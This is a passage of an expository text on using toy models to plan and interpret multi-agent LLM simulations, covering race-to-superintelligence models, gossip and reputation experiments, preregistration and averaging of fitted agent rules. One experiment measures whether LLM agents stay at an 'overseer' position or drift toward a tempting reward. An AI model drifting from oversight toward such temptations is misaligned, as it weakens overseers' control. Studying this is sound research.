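Suppose each round of the repeated game has a chance w of being followed by another. A player who always cooperates with Tit for Tat can expect 3/(1 − w) points in total. One who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − w²). Cooperating is better than alternating if 3(1 + w) is greater than 5, so w must be above two-thirds. Always defecting is also worse than cooperating at that point. Steady cooperation with Tit for Tat therefore earns the most points of the three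 only if the chance of the match ending after each round is below one-third.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments on both sides of this threshold. They put language models in a population of 24 players with ten classic strategies, including Tit for Tat, and told the models how likely each match was to end. After each phase of a tournament, strategies that had scored well became more common. The table shows how often two models cooperated.

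| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as the threshold would suggest, but GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to. In the tournament with very short matches, Gemini grew from two players to 16, while GPT-4o mini and Tit for Tat died out by the third phase.

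The models also reacted differently to being exploited. In one tournament, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 63% of the time afterwards, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Payne and Alloui-Cros regard such differences as stable "strategic fingerprints". They ran each tournament only once, and all three models are now old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But the contrast between 2% and 96% is too large to attribute to chance. It shows that although we can use payoffs to calculate the threshold at which an agent's incentives change, we still have to measure whether the agent responds to them.

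### What a toy model can forecast

A toy model can support a conditional forecast. For example, if agents make occasional mistakes and are no more forgiving than Tit for Tat, long-term cooperation between them will be fragile. An engineer can use this forecast without knowing how often real agents cooperate, by checking how often they misread messages and adjusting how readily they forgive.

A toy model can also support a forecast about direction, such as that more competitors will mean less caution. The direction of an effect often stays the same even when changes to the model alter every number in it, and something similar seems to be true of experiments with LLM agents. But such a forecast depends on everything else staying the same. In the original race model, suppose a government increases its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 by measures that anger its rival, and enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A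 larger lead reliably increases the leader's safety and greater enmity reliably reduces it, so we need the numbers to tell which effect is stronger. In this case, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.33, and the probability of disaster rises from 60% to 67%.

A model's thresholds are more informative than the directions of its effects, but they depend more on the inputs. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or observe a moratorium. A country that races and wins avoids catastrophe with probability 0.85, and one that pauses and wins always avoids it. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Suppose the countries are equally matched, a catastrophe is worth 0, and racing against a pausing rival raises the chance of winning from 50% to 80%. If both pause,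 each can expect 1 − 0.5W. A country that races alone can expect 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × (1 − W), or 0.88 − 0.2W. Racing alone is then better only if W is greater than 0.4, so a moratorium could be in both countries' interest when W is smaller. But if a country that races and wins avoids catastrophe with probability 0.95, the threshold drops to about 0.13. The model's useful forecast is that a moratorium becomes easier to sustain as countries come to believe that racing is dangerous. The 0.4 threshold is less useful because it is only as reliable as the assumed values of 0.85 and 80%.

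None of these models can predict when something will happen. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose once and time isn't represented, while a round in the other models could be a week or a year. The models also can't give real-world probabilities until somebody measures their inputs. For example, researchers had to measure individual LLM agents before they could use the majority-following model to predict what groups would do. For the AI race, we would need to know at least how much time developers save by skipping safety work and how bad they consider a rival's success compared with a disaster. We may be able to measure the first inside a company, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure the second, so the 60% in the worked example should never appear in a forecast.

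### The trouble with similar false models

Levins hoped that robustness analysis would find truth at "the intersection of independent lies". But according to *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), Nancy Cartwright, James Woodward, and Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober all argue against treating agreement between models as evidence. The models may all share a false assumption, as Šešelja noted about the versions of Schelling's model.

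This objection applies to the first table, because all four versions assume two teams that know the size of the lead, choose once, and suffer equally from a disaster. More versions with the same assumptions would not make us more confident about real races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes two identical players, and describes this as standard in economic models of such races. If that assumption is wrong, the models that share it can all agree on a wrong conclusion.

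The objection is right about counting versions, but robustness analysis also shows which assumptions a result needs, even if none of the models is true. Algebra shows that equal teams are certain to cause a disaster only if luck plays no part, and that Han's thresholds depend on speed. Researchers can use these results to decide where to look for evidence, and which claims to drop if they can't find any.

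Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models have less in common. *Model Pluralism* (2019) notes that robustness analysis of a single model does not cover models with a different structure. This matters for the claim about leads, which held under every small change but failed in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. The claim that more competitors make a race more dangerous has better support, because it holds for teams that copy one another and, in most cases, for teams that calculate their best choice.

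Even those models share the assumption that cutting corners saves time. In his reply to Orzack and Sober, Weisberg argues that modellers often have direct evidence for the basic parts of a model before they compare versions of it. Here, researchers could check whether teams that skip tests finish sooner, or lose the time again by repairing what they broke. If they lose it again, the agreement between the race models gives no reason to trust their shared result. If they don't, it is reasonable to put some trust in a result that follows from that assumption in every model.

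Researchers can also test how the players behave. In the original race model, the laggard always chooses less safety than the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a repeated race took more risks when they fell behind. This supports the direction of the model's effect, but only for people in a laboratory, who were playing for much smaller stakes than a company or a country would be. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested leading language models in a race of this kind, where an unsafe move advances a player by 1.5 steps instead of one but makes it more likely to lose everything. The models adopted more extreme policies than people did. A race model that assumes moderate, human-like players could therefore be wrong about a race between AI agents even if all its other assumptions were true.

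## Using a small model to design a large simulation

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AI agents that remember how others treated them will keep cooperating in a population of 5,000. The researcher could simulate all 5,000 agents for, say, 100 rounds. In each round, agents would pair up at random and decide whether to help their partners. Before paying for this run, the researcher could calculate how often the same two agents would meet.

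### How often agents meet again

An agent in a group of N has N − 1 possible partners, so over 100 rounds it meets each of them 100/(N − 1) times on average.

| Agents | Average meetings with a given partner |
|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3 |
| 40 | 2.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 |

With 5,000 agents, about 98% of pairs never meet, and about 99% of an agent's encounters are with strangers. Almost none of the agents' half a million decisions could depend on remembering a partner, so the researcher would learn very little about the agents if cooperation failed. It would take more than 26,000 rounds for pairs to meet an average of 5.3 times.

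*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* recounts that the biologist Robert Trivers listed a high probability of meeting again among the conditions for reciprocity. We can calculate how high that probability has to be. Suppose an agent that helps loses 1 unit and its partner gains 3. Half the agents play Tit for Tat, helping unless they remember that their partner refused last time, and the other half never help. Let q be the share of encounters in which an agent remembers its partner.

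- Two Tit for Tat players always help each other, and each gains 3 − 1 = 2.
- A Tit for Tat player that meets a defector loses 1, and the defector gains 3, unless the player remembers the defector. Then both get nothing.
- Two defectors get nothing.

A Tit for Tat player averages 1 − (1 − q)/2 per round, and a defector averages 3(1 − q)/2. Tit for Tat does better if q is greater than one half.

If each agent remembers its last 20 encounters, the probability that it remembers its current partner is 1 − (1 − 1/(N − 1))²⁰. This probability is 66% for 20 agents, 40% for 40 agents and 0.4% for 5,000. It falls to one half at about 30 agents, or at a little above 20 if the agents often start with empty memories. The researcher can therefore study the question with groups of 20, 30 and 40, which together need less than 2% of the decisions in the original plan.

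Wu and Xiao simulated rule-based agents with these payoffs and this length of memory. The agents played 50 rounds per generation, and strategies that earned more became more common in the next generation. Cooperation collapsed as the population grew from 20 to 40 agents. It returned when Wu and Xiao gave each agent a fixed partner. In another version, agents on a ring played only with their neighbours, and a minority of cooperators survived at every size from 10 agents to 100,000. So a larger population harmed cooperation only when it made agents less likely to meet again.

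### What the calculation settles in advance

The calculation helps with most of the decisions that the designer of a simulation has to make.

| Decision | What the calculation suggests |
|---|---|
| What to measure | How often agents remember their partner, as well as how often they help |
| What to vary | The length of memory relative to the number of agents |
| How many agents | 20, 30 and 40 |
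| How many rounds | Well over 20, so that memories fill up |
| What to compare with | The same agents with fixed partners |
| What counts as failure | Equal cooperation at 20 and 40 agents, although agents at 40 remember fewer partners |

Choosing what to vary probably saves the most money. Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg complain in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* that researchers using simulations often have to scan every combination of parameters before they can conclude anything. Ten group sizes and ten lengths of memory make 100 combinations. But q depends almost entirely on the length of memory divided by N − 1, so ten values of that ratio should be enough. The calculation also implies that 40 agents with a memory of 40 encounters should behave much like 20 agents with a memory of 20. A researcher can check this by simulating just those two cases, and if the results differ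 substantially, the small model has left out something important.

Lerman and colleagues also warn that a model of averages can mislead near a transition, because individual runs may end far from the average. The designer should therefore repeat the runs with 30 agents more often than the others. The starting mix also matters. If nearly all the agents already play Tit for Tat, a lone defector does worse than they do whenever q is above one third, which is true in groups of up to about 50. So a group of 40 might keep cooperating if it starts that way, but fail to become cooperative from an even mix.

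It is easy to measure the wrong thing, and Wu and Xiao list several checks. One is whether the measure means the same thing at every group size. Unanimity fails this check because even a small, constant rate of dissent makes it rare in a large group, as happens in the majority-following model. A researcher who recorded only unanimity would report that consensus breaks down in large groups, even though the agents behave the same way at every size. The share of agents who agree is a better measure.

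Another check is whether there is room for an effect. In one of Wu and Xiao's simulations, punishment seemed useless at every group size because nearly all the agents were already cooperating. When Wu and Xiao changed the settings so that cooperation was around 80%, punishment had an effect, and it was about the same at every size. They also recommend excluding the last round if the agents know when the game will end, and checking that a slow process has had time to finish.

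### Exposure and response

Wu and Xiao combine these ideas in a procedure they call an audit, which is meant to predict how a social mechanism will change as a population grows. They write the effect of a mechanism in a population of N agents as

E(N) = q₁(N)Δ₁(N) + q₂(N)Δ₂(N) + … + interactions.

E(N) is the difference in behaviour between a population with the mechanism and an otherwise identical one without it. Each term in E(N) describes one pathway by which information can reach a decision. The exposure, q, is the share of decisions that the information reaches, and the response, Δ, is how much the information changes a decision it reaches. A researcher can often calculate exposure from the simulation's code, but has to measure a language model's response.

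The last term is needed because pathways can affect one another. For example, an agent might refuse to help a partner because it remembers being cheated or because another agent has warned it about that partner. If both happen, it still refuses only once, so adding the two effects would count that refusal twice.

In Wu and Xiao's simulation of gossip, an agent whose partner refuses to help warns four other agents chosen at random. Agents without a warning help 65% of the time on average. A warning cuts an agent's probability of helping to a fifth of its usual value, or 13% on average, so the response is −0.52. Multiplying this response by the exposure Wu and Xiao measured reproduces the effects they measured.

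| Version | Exposure | Exposure × response | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warnings, smallest group | 0.75 | −0.39 | −0.387 |
| Private warnings, largest group | 0.013 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Public record | 0.93 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

Agents reacted to warnings in the same way in the smallest group, which had ten agents, and the largest, which had 1,000, but in the largest group they rarely had a warning about their current partner. With a public record that every agent could read, the effect stayed near −0.48 at all sizes. Making agents more responsive to warnings would have done little for gossip in the largest group, though someone who saw only that gossip had stopped working there might have tried it. The effect would have been less than one percentage point even if every agent with a warning about its partner had refused to help.

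A single line of code can have the same result. In another simulation, agents shunned partners with a reputation below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each refusal lowered the refuser's reputation by 0.6/N, where N is the number of agents, as if a few reports had been averaged over the whole population. This penalty was 0.06 in a group of ten but 0.0006 in a group of 1,000, where reputations recovered much faster than they fell. The effect of reputation on helping shrank from −0.43 to zero as the group grew. When Wu and Xiao replaced 0.6/N with a fixed 0.15, the effect stayed near −0.45.

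Adding agents doesn't always add information either. In a third simulation, each agent had a private clue that was right 60% of the time, and the group had to choose between two answers. When the agents voted independently, the majority was right 75% of the time with 11 agents and almost always with 100,000. When they voted in turn and could see the earlier votes, each agent ignored its own clue once one answer was two votes ahead. The group then followed whichever answer first got that lead, which was the right one with probability 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, however many agents voted. On average, only about four votes reflected a private clue, so a designer would gain no accuracy by making this group larger.

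### Where gossip fails

The audit can also predict roughly how large a group has to be before gossip fails. Suppose an agent's partner refuses to help with probability k per round, the agent then warns f others, and each warning lasts τ rounds on average. Agents then hold about kfτ warnings each, spread over N − 1 possible partners. As long as warnings rarely overlap, the exposure is therefore about

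q = kfτ/(N − 1).

In the gossip simulation, k was about 0.35, each agent warned four others (f = 4), and a warning lasted ten rounds (τ = 10). These values give an exposure of 1.4% for 1,000 agents, close to the 1.3% that Wu and Xiao measured. If gossip needs some minimum exposure to work, the population at which it fails should be proportional to fτ. In their tests of this law, Wu and Xiao compared agents that warned six others for ten rounds with agents that warned three others for 20 rounds, so fτ was 60 in both cases. Both reached the minimum exposure at a population of about 63.

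To test the law more generally, they fitted an exponent that describes how the failure point changes with fτ. An exponent of 1 means that ten times the reach or lifetime allows ten times the population. They got 1.00, with an uncertainty range of 0.97 to 1.04.

This was their second attempt. In the first, the exponent was 0.245, so a tenfold increase in fτ would have raised the limit by only about 75%. That was outside the range they had written down beforehand, so the law failed its test. Agents in the first design could hold only 20 warnings, so in a group that gossips a lot, new warnings replaced old ones in much less time than τ. For the second attempt, Wu and Xiao gave the agents unlimited memory and changed how they defined failure, so they cannot say which change mattered. Their formula for lost warnings is probably not the whole explanation, because even if every agent refused to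 help in every round, the formula would give an exponent of about 0.4 for the settings they list.

LLM agents can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the first design may be more realistic. A designer shouldn't assume that more gossip will always allow a larger group, and should record how long warnings last.

An earlier theory also links the amount of gossip to the size of the group. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, modeled people who judge each other by whom they help. Refusing to help a bad person is acceptable, but people who disagree about who is bad will see some justified refusals as unfair, and cooperation can break down. Gossip brings their opinions closer together. In each round of gossip about a person, everyone adopts a random peer's opinion of that person.

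Kawakatsu and colleagues derived the minimum number of rounds of gossip that lets an established cooperative group resist defectors. If help is worth five times what the helper gives up and people make mistakes 2% of the time, their formula gives about 0.12 rounds per member, or 12 rounds for a group of 100 and about 590 for a group of 5,000. They also show that gossip among peers is equivalent to sometimes consulting a single shared source. By the same formula, each member would need to consult that source only about a third of the time, whatever the size of the group. This is a second reason to include a public record in any large simulation of gossip, at least as a comparison.

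### Measuring how language models respond

To measure the response, Wu and Xiao gave language models one decision at a time. A model could transfer 1 credit, and its partner would then receive 3. Some prompts included a note from another participant that the partner had kept its credit in an earlier round, and others had the same note about somebody else. The table shows how often each model transferred the credit, out of 24 decisions per condition.

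| Model | No report | Report about partner | Report about someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning on | 92% | 0% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 100% | 100% | 96% |

These are essentially the refusal trials needed to test the gossip algebra. Most of the models act on a warning, as assumed in the algebra. Claude Opus 4.8 does so half the time, which roughly halves the size of group that gossip can keep honest. DeepSeek did not act on the warning when its reasoning mode was off, although the weights are the same in both modes. A designer who measured the response in one mode and ran the simulation in the other would get the wrong answer at every group size.

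How a prompt words a warning can also determine what happens as the group grows. Some prompts included only the number of participants who had complained about the partner, while others also included the total and the percentage, such as 25 of 200, or 12.5%. The table shows how often two models gave after 25 complaints.

| Model and format | 40 participants | 200 participants | 1,000 participants |
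|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, count | 75% | 71% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, percentage | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek with reasoning, count | 21% | 50% | 17% |
| DeepSeek with reasoning, percentage | 4% | 33% | 54% |

The complaints in the count format were milder, so only the trend along each row is meaningful. With counts, Wu and Xiao found no consistent effect of the stated number of participants, though with 24 decisions per condition they could have missed a moderate one. With percentages, both models became more forgiving as the total rose, Sonnet abruptly and DeepSeek gradually. Reporting complaints as a percentage makes the response in the equation depend on N, so gossip can weaken in a large group even if every agent reads every warning.

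This doesn't hold for every model. When the prompt said that 0.3% of participants had complained (three of 1,000), GPT-5.5 still gave only 17% of the time and Gemini 4%. So a designer can't pick a format from general principles and has to test the format the simulation will use.

Wu and Xiao then put language models into a small society with one scripted defector, while ordinary code passed the notes between them. In a group of eight, gossip led to ten refusals, some of which set off further refusals because a refusal could also be reported. In a group of 64, gossip reached none of the 945 decisions. Excluding the final round, exposure times response equaled the total effect exactly at both sizes, but the match at 64 is not very informative because both values were zero.

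They needed the scripted defector because language models left to themselves gave almost every time until the final round. This held across twelve versions of the prompt, including some with different payoffs. In such a group, a mechanism that punishes selfishness has almost no selfishness to punish. A researcher who went straight to a simulation of 5,000 agents might have credited gossip for cooperation that would have happened without it. The researcher could discover this by running an identical population without gossip, but testing a few dozen single decisions would show the same thing with far less computation.

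The measurements also go out of date quickly. Without any information, the models gave in about 60% of decisions at first and in 93% within days, although Wu and Xiao were using the same model name. The directions of the main effects were more stable. A report about the partner still reduced giving, and a report about someone else still made no clear difference. It therefore seems reasonable to design a simulation around the direction of an effect measured last month, but a threshold that depends on an exact rate needs a new measurement just before the run.

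### Writing the prediction down first

A small model lets researchers state in advance which result would count against it, but this only helps if they cannot quietly revise that statement later. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that researchers should publicly commit to their hypotheses, prompts, models and analysis before they collect data. She tested whether an irrelevant number influences language models' estimates, using 2,430 reasonable versions of the same experiment. Depending on the version, the estimates moved strongly towards the number, were unaffected by it or moved strongly away from it. Someone who tried many versions and reported only one could have supported any of these conclusions.

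Some economists have replied that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can repeat it. Vaccaro answers that low cost makes it easier to keep trying until something works, and readers never see the failed attempts. She seems right, and publishing the prompt does not solve this, because repeating the one version that worked will usually give the same result. Large simulations, by contrast, are so expensive that few people will repeat them, so a prediction written down beforehand may be the only protection readers get.

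Vaccaro's template allows pilot studies, which a simulation of agents nearly always needs. Researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried and can register rules for changing the design. In the gossip case, one rule might be to add smaller groups if warnings reach fewer than 5% of decisions in the pilot. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) similarly recommends time-stamped protocols for researchers who use simulations to compare statistical methods.

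Wu and Xiao wrote down predictions before most of their tests. For one test, they used a public software library for running tournaments like Axelrod's and predicted how much better or worse one strategy would do than another under 20 conditions. In one set of conditions, each agent had a limited number of turns to divide among its opponents, so a larger population meant shorter matches. They predicted that a retaliating strategy would be ahead by 0.087 points per turn with 24 agents and behind by 1.575 with 48. They also predicted that it would stay ahead at every population size if match length were fixed. All 20 predictions were exactly right. Since the programs involve no chance, this mainly shows that Wu and Xiao had understood the code and done the arithmetic correctly. The test is still useful because they did not write the library.

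They made riskier predictions about language models. They told the models that three participants had complained out of a total of 8, 40, 200 or 1,000, and included the percentage. For DeepSeek, they predicted rates of 40% at 40 participants and 68% at 200 by drawing a smooth curve between the rates they had already measured at 8 and 1,000. The actual rates were 50% and 71%. The test was fairly easy to pass because they had allowed an error of 20 percentage points either way.

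For Claude Sonnet, they predicted that the total would make no difference, because it had made none when the prompt contained only counts. The prediction failed all four criteria they had set. Further tests showed that Sonnet's response switches sharply once an explicit percentage is high enough. Without the written prediction, they could easily have presented this switch as what they had expected. They had to limit their earlier claim to prompts without percentages. They list this test among 12 that failed, were inconclusive or turned out to have poor criteria.

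The audit is still far from proven as a method for designing large simulations. Wu and Xiao's paper is a preprint from August 2026, and they recorded their predictions in their own log, not with an independent registry. All their experiments on how language models respond to gossip use one simple game in which an agent gives or keeps. Their populations of up to 100,000 agents followed fixed rules, while the largest society of language models they describe had 64 members. So nobody has yet used the audit to predict what thousands of LLM agents will do and then tested the prediction by running them. The predicted population sizes are also rough. For another team's published model with limited memory, the audit predicted the right kind of collapse but at a population 2 to 2.5 times too small. That is accurate enough to choose which sizes to simulate, provided the designer covers a wide range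 around the prediction.

A failed prediction can mean either that the theory is wrong or that it doesn't apply. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, planned how to tell these apart before running the experiment. In each run, 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose one of 16 positions. One position paid a bonus, which represents control by an overseer. Rewards elsewhere rose towards a peak 12 steps away, which represents a temptation. A smooth mathematical model predicted that doubling the temptation would double the agents' average distance from the overseer's position, and that doubling the bonus would halve it. The model assumes that the agents remain spread out, so Qian set a minimum spread below which the results would not count for or against the model.

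Qian first spent $8.76 on a small trial, which confirmed that the agents responded to the bonus and the temptation. He then did the 72 main runs. The agents bunched together in every run and their spread never reached the minimum, so he followed his own rule and reported that he had not found the conditions to which the model applies. A cruder calculation, which compared the bonus with the highest reward at the peak, predicted the results better. Whenever the bonus was larger, all 20 agents ended up at the overseer's position. When the two payments were similar, the group ended up at either the overseer's position or the peak, depending on chance. The whole project, including a separate experiment on betting, cost $138.76.

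## When the details of individual agents can be ignored

In the majority-following model, one number per language model was enough to predict whether a group would agree. De Marzo and colleagues could ignore everything else about the language models, including how they were trained and how they write. Physicists often do the same with molecules. A thimble of water contains more than 10²² of them, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict whether it will boil.

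*Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), a review of physicists' models of opinion and language, explains this by universality. Universality means that, in most situations, a system's large-scale behaviour depends on a few general features, such as its symmetries and conservation laws, not on microscopic details. Batterman and Rice use the same idea to argue that a lattice gas explains how water flows. But *Socio-economic inequalities* (2014) describes universality as specific to critical phenomena, such as the transition at which a heated magnet loses its magnetism. Nobody has shown that groups of LLM agents are usually near such a transition.

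A more modest principle, that agents' independent deviations average out in large groups, applies much more widely. If each of 100 agents independently works with probability 0.6, the share at work will typically differ from 60% by about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 agents, it will differ by only about 0.5 points. The error shrinks as 1/√N for N agents, but only if their deviations are independent. So before ignoring the details of individual agents, a researcher should ask whether anything makes them deviate together.

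### Replacing an agent with a few numbers

Itkin, who measured how newer models follow majorities, built a general method on this principle. He gives a language model the prompts from an existing simulation and collects a few hundred to a few thousand decisions. He then fits a rule with 2 to 12 parameters to those decisions and uses a laptop to simulate a large population of agents that follow the rule.

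His main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. His rule has one curve for working and one for spending, each with six parameters. Collecting 3,000 decisions from DeepSeek cost him $0.44. One or two thousand were enough if the rule used at least four features of an agent's situation. With fewer features, extra decisions didn't help.

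The method can involve two simplifications that are easy to confuse. One replaces a language model with a fitted rule, and the other replaces a whole population with a single average agent. Itkin's theory is mostly about the second. It predicts how the error of the average agent changes with N, but not how well the fitted rule imitates the language model.

### What the agents perceive

Itkin argues that what agents perceive largely determines whether a model can replace them with an average agent. Suppose agents decide how much to spend after hearing the inflation rate.

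- **One global signal.** If every agent hears the same figure, the average agent can respond to that figure too. Only independent random variation remains, so the error shrinks as 1/√N.
- **Community signals.** Suppose there are ten communities, each of which mishears the figure by about 0.2, and spending changes one for one with the figure. Everyone in a community is then wrong together, and the population's average is typically off by 0.2/√10, or about 0.06. This is as true of a million agents as of a thousand. The error falls only if there are more communities, or if the researcher gives each community its own average agent.
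- **Neighbours' signals.** If agents respond only to their neighbours, the error depends on who is connected to whom. In a population split between two opposed camps, for example, the average agent is neutral, so it misses the polarization completely.

OASIS, the social media simulation, can be in either of the first two situations. Its Reddit version shows everyone a single ranking of posts, while its other recommender shows agents posts that match their interests. Itkin found that the average agent's error almost disappeared in large populations with the single ranking, but not with community feeds. Switching recommenders may therefore change whether a simple model works.

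Memory is another source of error, because agents that perceive the same thing may respond differently if they have different pasts. Itkin measured this by giving DeepSeek a history of conversations and asking for its updated opinion. Its opinion moved 27% of the way towards the view in the latest conversation. Earlier conversations together had 47% as much weight as the latest one, and nearly all of that came from the most recent few. A model of these agents can therefore include only a short history.

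Small errors can also build up over time. Suppose a model introduces an error of 0.01 at each step. If the group's dynamics shrink existing errors by a fifth per step, the total never exceeds 0.05. If the dynamics enlarge them by a tenth per step, the total could reach 0.98 after 25 steps, which would make the model's predictions useless for opinions that range from −1 to 1. Such growth is a particular danger near tipping points, where a slight majority can grow into a large one.

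### Why averaging fails for a curved response

If each agent misperceives a signal independently, we might expect the mistakes to cancel. They do if the response to the signal is a straight line, but not if it is curved. When the true signal is g, an agent that misperceives it by d responds with approximately

A(g + d) ≈ A(g) + A′d + ½A″d².

Here A is the agents' average response to a signal, A′ is its slope and A″ is its curvature. Suppose A′ = 1 and A″ = 0.5, and half the agents perceive the signal as 0.2 higher than it is while the other half perceive it as 0.2 lower. The first half respond 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21 too strongly, and the second half respond 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19 too weakly. The population's average response is therefore 0.01 higher than the average agent's, however many agents there are.

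More generally, let the misperceptions have an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The term A′d then averages out, and the last term leaves an error of ½A″s². The random part of the error is about A′s/√N. The two parts are equal when the population is

N* = 4A′²/(A″²s²).

In the example, N* is 4/(0.25 × 0.04) = 400.

| Agents | Random error | Error from curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
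| 400 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

Well beyond N*, the total error levels off at about 0.01. Doubling the curvature would lower N* to 100 and raise the remaining error to 0.02. Curvature adds no error when all agents perceive the same signal, because the average agent can respond to exactly that signal.

Itkin calculated N* for the two curves he had fitted to DeepSeek's decisions. The spending curve is nearly straight, so its N* is about 25,000. The work curve flattens out because the probability of working can't exceed 1, and its N* is about 29. With 1,000 agents, adding more would still improve predictions of spending based on the average agent, but predictions of work would stay off by 0.018.

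He found this effect because two of his predictions failed. He had made five predictions for each curve, and all five held for spending. For work, he had predicted that independent misperceptions would average out, but the error stayed at 0.018 from 100 agents to 3,200. He had also predicted that going from five communities to 80 would cut the error to a quarter, but it fell only to about half. He worked out afterwards that curvature accounts for both results. His calculation fits them closely with no adjustable parameters, though he already knew the results when he made it.

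Itkin then repeated the test on 13 sets of decisions from models by five companies. His main predictions, about global and community signals, held for all but GPT-4o mini. N* varied from about 140 to about 100,000, so a researcher has to measure it for each model. N* is also a rough figure. For DeepSeek's work curve, the formula gave 29, but Itkin got about 140 when he read N* off the simulated errors.

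These tests compared the average agent with populations of fitted rules, not live language models. They are good evidence that Itkin did the mathematics of averaging correctly, but much weaker evidence about how a real society of LLMs would behave.

### Eight simulations on a laptop

Itkin also used fitted rules to reproduce results from eight published simulations.

| Simulation | What agents respond to | What Itkin reproduced |
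|---|---|---|
| EconAgent, an economy | Economy-wide prices and wages | Slower wage growth when unemployment is high |
| AgentTorch, an epidemic in New York | City-wide case numbers, but infection spreads by contact | Average agent works for behaviour but overstates the peak of infections |
| OASIS, social media | One ranking or community feeds | Herding with one ranking, polarization with community feeds |
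| AgentSociety, a city | Neighbours and long memory | Polarization, once the model includes pairs of agents and memory |
| The majority-following experiment | Everyone's opinions | The same tanh curve in newer models |
| A town epidemic | Symptoms and the town's infection rate | A peak one-seventh as high when agents can stay home |
| LLMTraveler, commuting | Remembered travel times | Travel times 4.7% above the theoretical equilibrium |
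| Smallville, a town of 25 | Acquaintances and long memory | News of a party reaches 11.4 agents on average, compared with 13 originally |

Some of these results were reproduced only loosely. Itkin mostly used DeepSeek instead of the original language models, and he acknowledges that none of the eight results exactly matches the original model's published number. For Smallville, he also had to guess how many acquaintances each agent had. With six, the news reached close to the published 13 agents, but with four it reached about seven, and with ten about 19. More convincingly, the news reached all 25 agents when every agent could talk to every other, so the local structure clearly mattered.

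He failed with a ninth simulation, a stock market called TwinMarket. His fitted traders followed trends and copied one another, but the market didn't produce the frequent extreme price changes seen in real ones. Those changes appeared only when he increased the effect of trades on prices, and he could not measure that effect by asking a language model for decisions. Even an accurate model of each agent may not be enough if the researcher doesn't know how the environment responds to the agents' actions.

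### Two economic laws in EconAgent

The reanalysis of EconAgent shows how a simple model can test what a complicated simulation has demonstrated. *EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) simulated 100 households with GPT-3.5 and checked the results against two regularities in real economies. Under Okun's law, output grows more slowly when unemployment rises, and the correlation in the simulation was −0.918. Under the Phillips curve, wages grow more slowly when unemployment is high, and the correlation was −0.619. Simulations whose agents followed conventional rules got the sign of the Phillips curve wrong.

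Okun's law is an accounting identity in EconAgent. Every working agent produces 168 units of goods a month, and real output is the number of units produced multiplied by a fixed price. If a share u of 100 agents is unemployed, the rest produce 12 × 100 × 168 × (1 − u) units a year, or 201,600 × (1 − u). When unemployment rises from 5% to 10%, output therefore has to fall by 5.3%, however the agents decide whether to work. Itkin replaced the households with agents that made this decision by flipping a coin, and got a correlation of −0.998.

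*SimCity* (2025), a later simulation of urban development, also uses both regularities as major tests of plausibility, as Li and colleagues did. It simulates firms as well, so its output may depend on more than the number of workers. A designer can check this by running the simulation with agents that choose at random, which takes almost no compute.

The Phillips curve does reflect the agents' behaviour. Wages in EconAgent rise when goods are scarce and fall when they are in surplus. If fewer agents work and nothing else changes, goods become scarcer and wages rise, which is the opposite of the Phillips curve, so the agents' decisions must reverse this effect. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to spending, because agents planned to spend significantly less in the year with the highest unemployment than in the year with the lowest. Itkin attributes it to work, because agents that work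 more when prices are rising produce the same pattern. In his version of the economy, changes in spending alone could bring the correlation down only to about −0.43, while changes in work could bring it to −0.80.

That is a good reason to doubt that spending is the whole explanation, if Itkin rebuilt the economy accurately. It doesn't show that the original GPT-3.5 agents worked more when prices rose. Li and colleagues found that prices had a significant effect on willingness to work for 58 of their 100 agents, but their table doesn't give the direction of the effect. Anyone with the original records could check it.

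The strength of the Phillips curve also depended on the prompt. Itkin varied whether DeepSeek reasoned before deciding and whether the prompt described inflation in plain or dramatic words. The table shows the resulting correlations for 100 agents.

| | Plain words | Dramatic words |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| With reasoning | −0.73 | −0.66 |

Related models gave −0.78 and −0.84 with a reasoning prompt. Since the results varied this much, it isn't impressive that one of them was close to the published −0.619. The effect of reasoning is more informative, because it was large with both wordings. Finding it by running the full simulation many times would have taken much more computation.

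### Sharing a language model among many agents

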